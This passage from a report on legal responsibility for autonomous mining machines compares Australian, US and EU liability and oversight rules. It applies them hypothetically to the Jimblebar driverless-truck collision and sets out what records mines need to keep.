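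National rules may follow. A review of the model safety laws, released in October 2026, calls for a national AI strategy that would address work allocation and reduced worker control, according to ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). Ministers would have to agree to the review's 21 recommendations and each state would have to change its law, as Hall & Wilcox's *Model WHS Laws Best Practice Review Has Landed* (2026) points out.

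### Liability without fault in the United States

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 makes the mine operator liable for a civil penalty whenever someone breaks a mandatory safety standard at the mine. The government doesn't have to prove the operator was careless, though carelessness raises the penalty. The Act counts independent contractors working at a mine as operators, so a truck supplier with technicians on site could face a penalty too.

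Under US law, directors, officers and agents are personally liable if they knowingly authorised, ordered or carried out a violation. The commission that hears these cases treats a person as acting knowingly if they had reason to know of the problem. Ordinary miners face civil penalties only for breaking smoking rules, so US law protects them better than Australian law does from taking the legal blame for failures they had little control over, though they can still lose their jobs.

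For a driverless truck, the difficulty is often the wording of the standards. At surface metal mines such as Copper One, equipment operators must keep control of a moving machine and match its speed to the road and the traffic. If a driverless truck takes a wet ramp too fast, a lawyer could dispute whether anyone was its operator under that rule. No published ruling appears to settle the point. The mine company would still be the obvious party to hold responsible, since it put the truck on the ramp.

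### What European Union law requires

Three EU laws are relevant, but their main rules are either very new or still to come. The laws apply to equipment sold or used in the EU, such as a loader at Kiirunavaara in Sweden, and would not have governed a truck in Australia.

| Law | Does it reach mining equipment? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, including mobile machines, but not mine winding gear | Main duties start on 20 January 2027; the 2006 Machinery Directive applies until then |
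| AI Act, Article 14 | Only AI that the Act classes as high-risk | Starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes, including software | Applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026 |

The Machinery Regulation deals most directly with trucks and loaders. An autonomous machine must have a supervisory function where relevant, and must not run while that function is off. The supervisor must receive complete and accurate information about what the machine is doing and a warning when someone needs to intervene, and may start or stop it remotely only when able to see its working area, directly or indirectly. If this last rule had applied in Western Australia, it might have prevented a restart while someone was boarding, but only if it covered restarts by the software itself.

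A company can take on the manufacturer's duties if it substantially modifies a machine in a way that the maker did not plan and that creates new risks. This matters for businesses that fit driving systems to other makers' trucks.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and stop it safely. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action at a mine, so supervisory control can comply. Another article requires the business using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

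Much mining software falls outside these rules. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI under the Act, and a model that recommends a chemical dose is unlikely to be high-risk. The list of high-risk uses includes software that assigns tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, but not ordinary truck dispatch, which is based on distances and queues.

The position is less certain for safety functions in machines. As adopted in 2024, the Act covered AI in a safety function if the machine needed an independent assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, but lawyers could argue about whether that includes a model that stops changing after training. An amending law postponed the high-risk duties to the dates in the table, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital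 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). While negotiating that law, lawmakers also debated removing machinery from the Act's direct scope, so a truck maker should check the amended annexes before assuming that Article 14 applies to it.

Under the Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, an injured person can claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. But the directive does not cover damage to property used only for work. After a collision like the one at Jimblebar, an injured driver could claim for injuries under the directive, but the mine would need another legal basis to recover the cost of its truck.

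### The water cart collision, party by party

The Jimblebar collision, in which a driverless truck turned onto a loop that existed only in the control system, happened when the 1994 Act was in force. Applying today's duties to it is therefore hypothetical and does not show that anyone broke the law.

| Party | What they could control | What they might answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Mine operator | Procedures for opening roads | Letting staff release an unmarked loop |
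| Company officers | Resources and checks | Failing to ask whether those procedures worked |
| Staff who released the loop | Its status in the control system | Releasing it early, if they knew it had no markings |
| Control room operator | The order to use the loop | Ignoring the cart, if they knew it was nearby |
| Water cart driver | The cart's speed and direction | Missing the truck's path on the screen, if it was clear |
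| Truck and software supplier | Braking, displays and checks before a road opens | A design that failed to require a check on the ground, if one was practicable |

The case against the mine operator is the strongest, because WorkSafe WA found the operator's procedures for planning and assigning roads inadequate. The staff who released the loop may have followed those procedures exactly. If so, they might have to explain the error to a manager, but most of the blame would belong to whoever wrote or approved a process without a check.

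The control room operator and the water cart driver are most at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone, because the operator gave the last order and the driver was in the cart. An internal report could easily conclude that the operator should have checked for traffic and the driver should have watched the screen. Both criticisms might be partly fair, but neither person could have known that the map and the road didn't match by looking at only one of them.

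Too little is public about the supplier to judge its role. Its software might have warned staff that nobody had confirmed the junction on the ground, or it might have had no such feature. The truck can't deserve blame or pay a fine, so responsibility for its late braking must rest with whoever set its speed, designed its sensors, or decided that it could share the road.

Matthias's responsibility gap hardly applies to this collision, because nothing in the public account suggests that learned behaviour caused it. A person opened a road in the software before anyone had marked it in the pit, and a company can assign and supervise the job of opening roads like any other.

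There seems to be no public report of a prosecution or court ruling over autonomous mining equipment, though a small case might never have reached the news. Mines therefore have little guidance on how a court would divide responsibility among an operator, a supplier and the person at the screen.

### Records that show who decided what

Without good records, investigators may blame the person whose name is easiest to find. A log that contains only a controller's click can't show what the controller saw or how long they had to decide. To reconstruct a decision, a mine needs to record at least those details along with the click.

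| Record | What it would show in the water cart collision |
|---|---|
| Inputs | When the truck detected the cart, and what position the cart was sending |
| Software and map version | Which program was running, and who released the loop |
| Limits in force | The truck's speed limit and permitted path |
| Alarms | What appeared on the driver's screen, and when |
| Human commands | What the control room ordered, and whether anyone tried to stop the truck |
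| The machine's response | When the brakes engaged, and how quickly the truck slowed |

The last row needs its own record because a command and its result can differ, as the lamp at Three Mile Island showed. For a learned model, the mine should also keep a copy of the exact version used, so that engineers can rerun it on the recorded inputs. For an AI agent, the mine should keep the instructions and files the agent received and every request it made to other software.

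All the clocks must agree. Suppose the truck's clock is two seconds behind the control room's, and the truck and a cart are approaching each other at 40 kilometres an hour each. Each covers 22 metres in two seconds, so an investigator who combined the two logs could misjudge the gap between them by 44 metres. That is enough to make a late response look timely.

Western Australia's code recommends logging changes to the control system, operating practices and settings. It also calls for a mine's project plan to cover how controllers record data and how staff will investigate failures. But its list of responsibilities doesn't specify how long a mine should keep the records or who owns them. A mine should settle both in its contract with the supplier, since the supplier may hold the data that would explain its own product's mistake.

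The EU rules are more specific. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine must be able to log new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. Data on decisions made by software-based safety systems must remain available for one year. A business using high-risk AI must normally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Some of these periods are shorter than the time DMIRS took to report on the boarding incident, so a mine should save every relevant record as soon as an incident happens.
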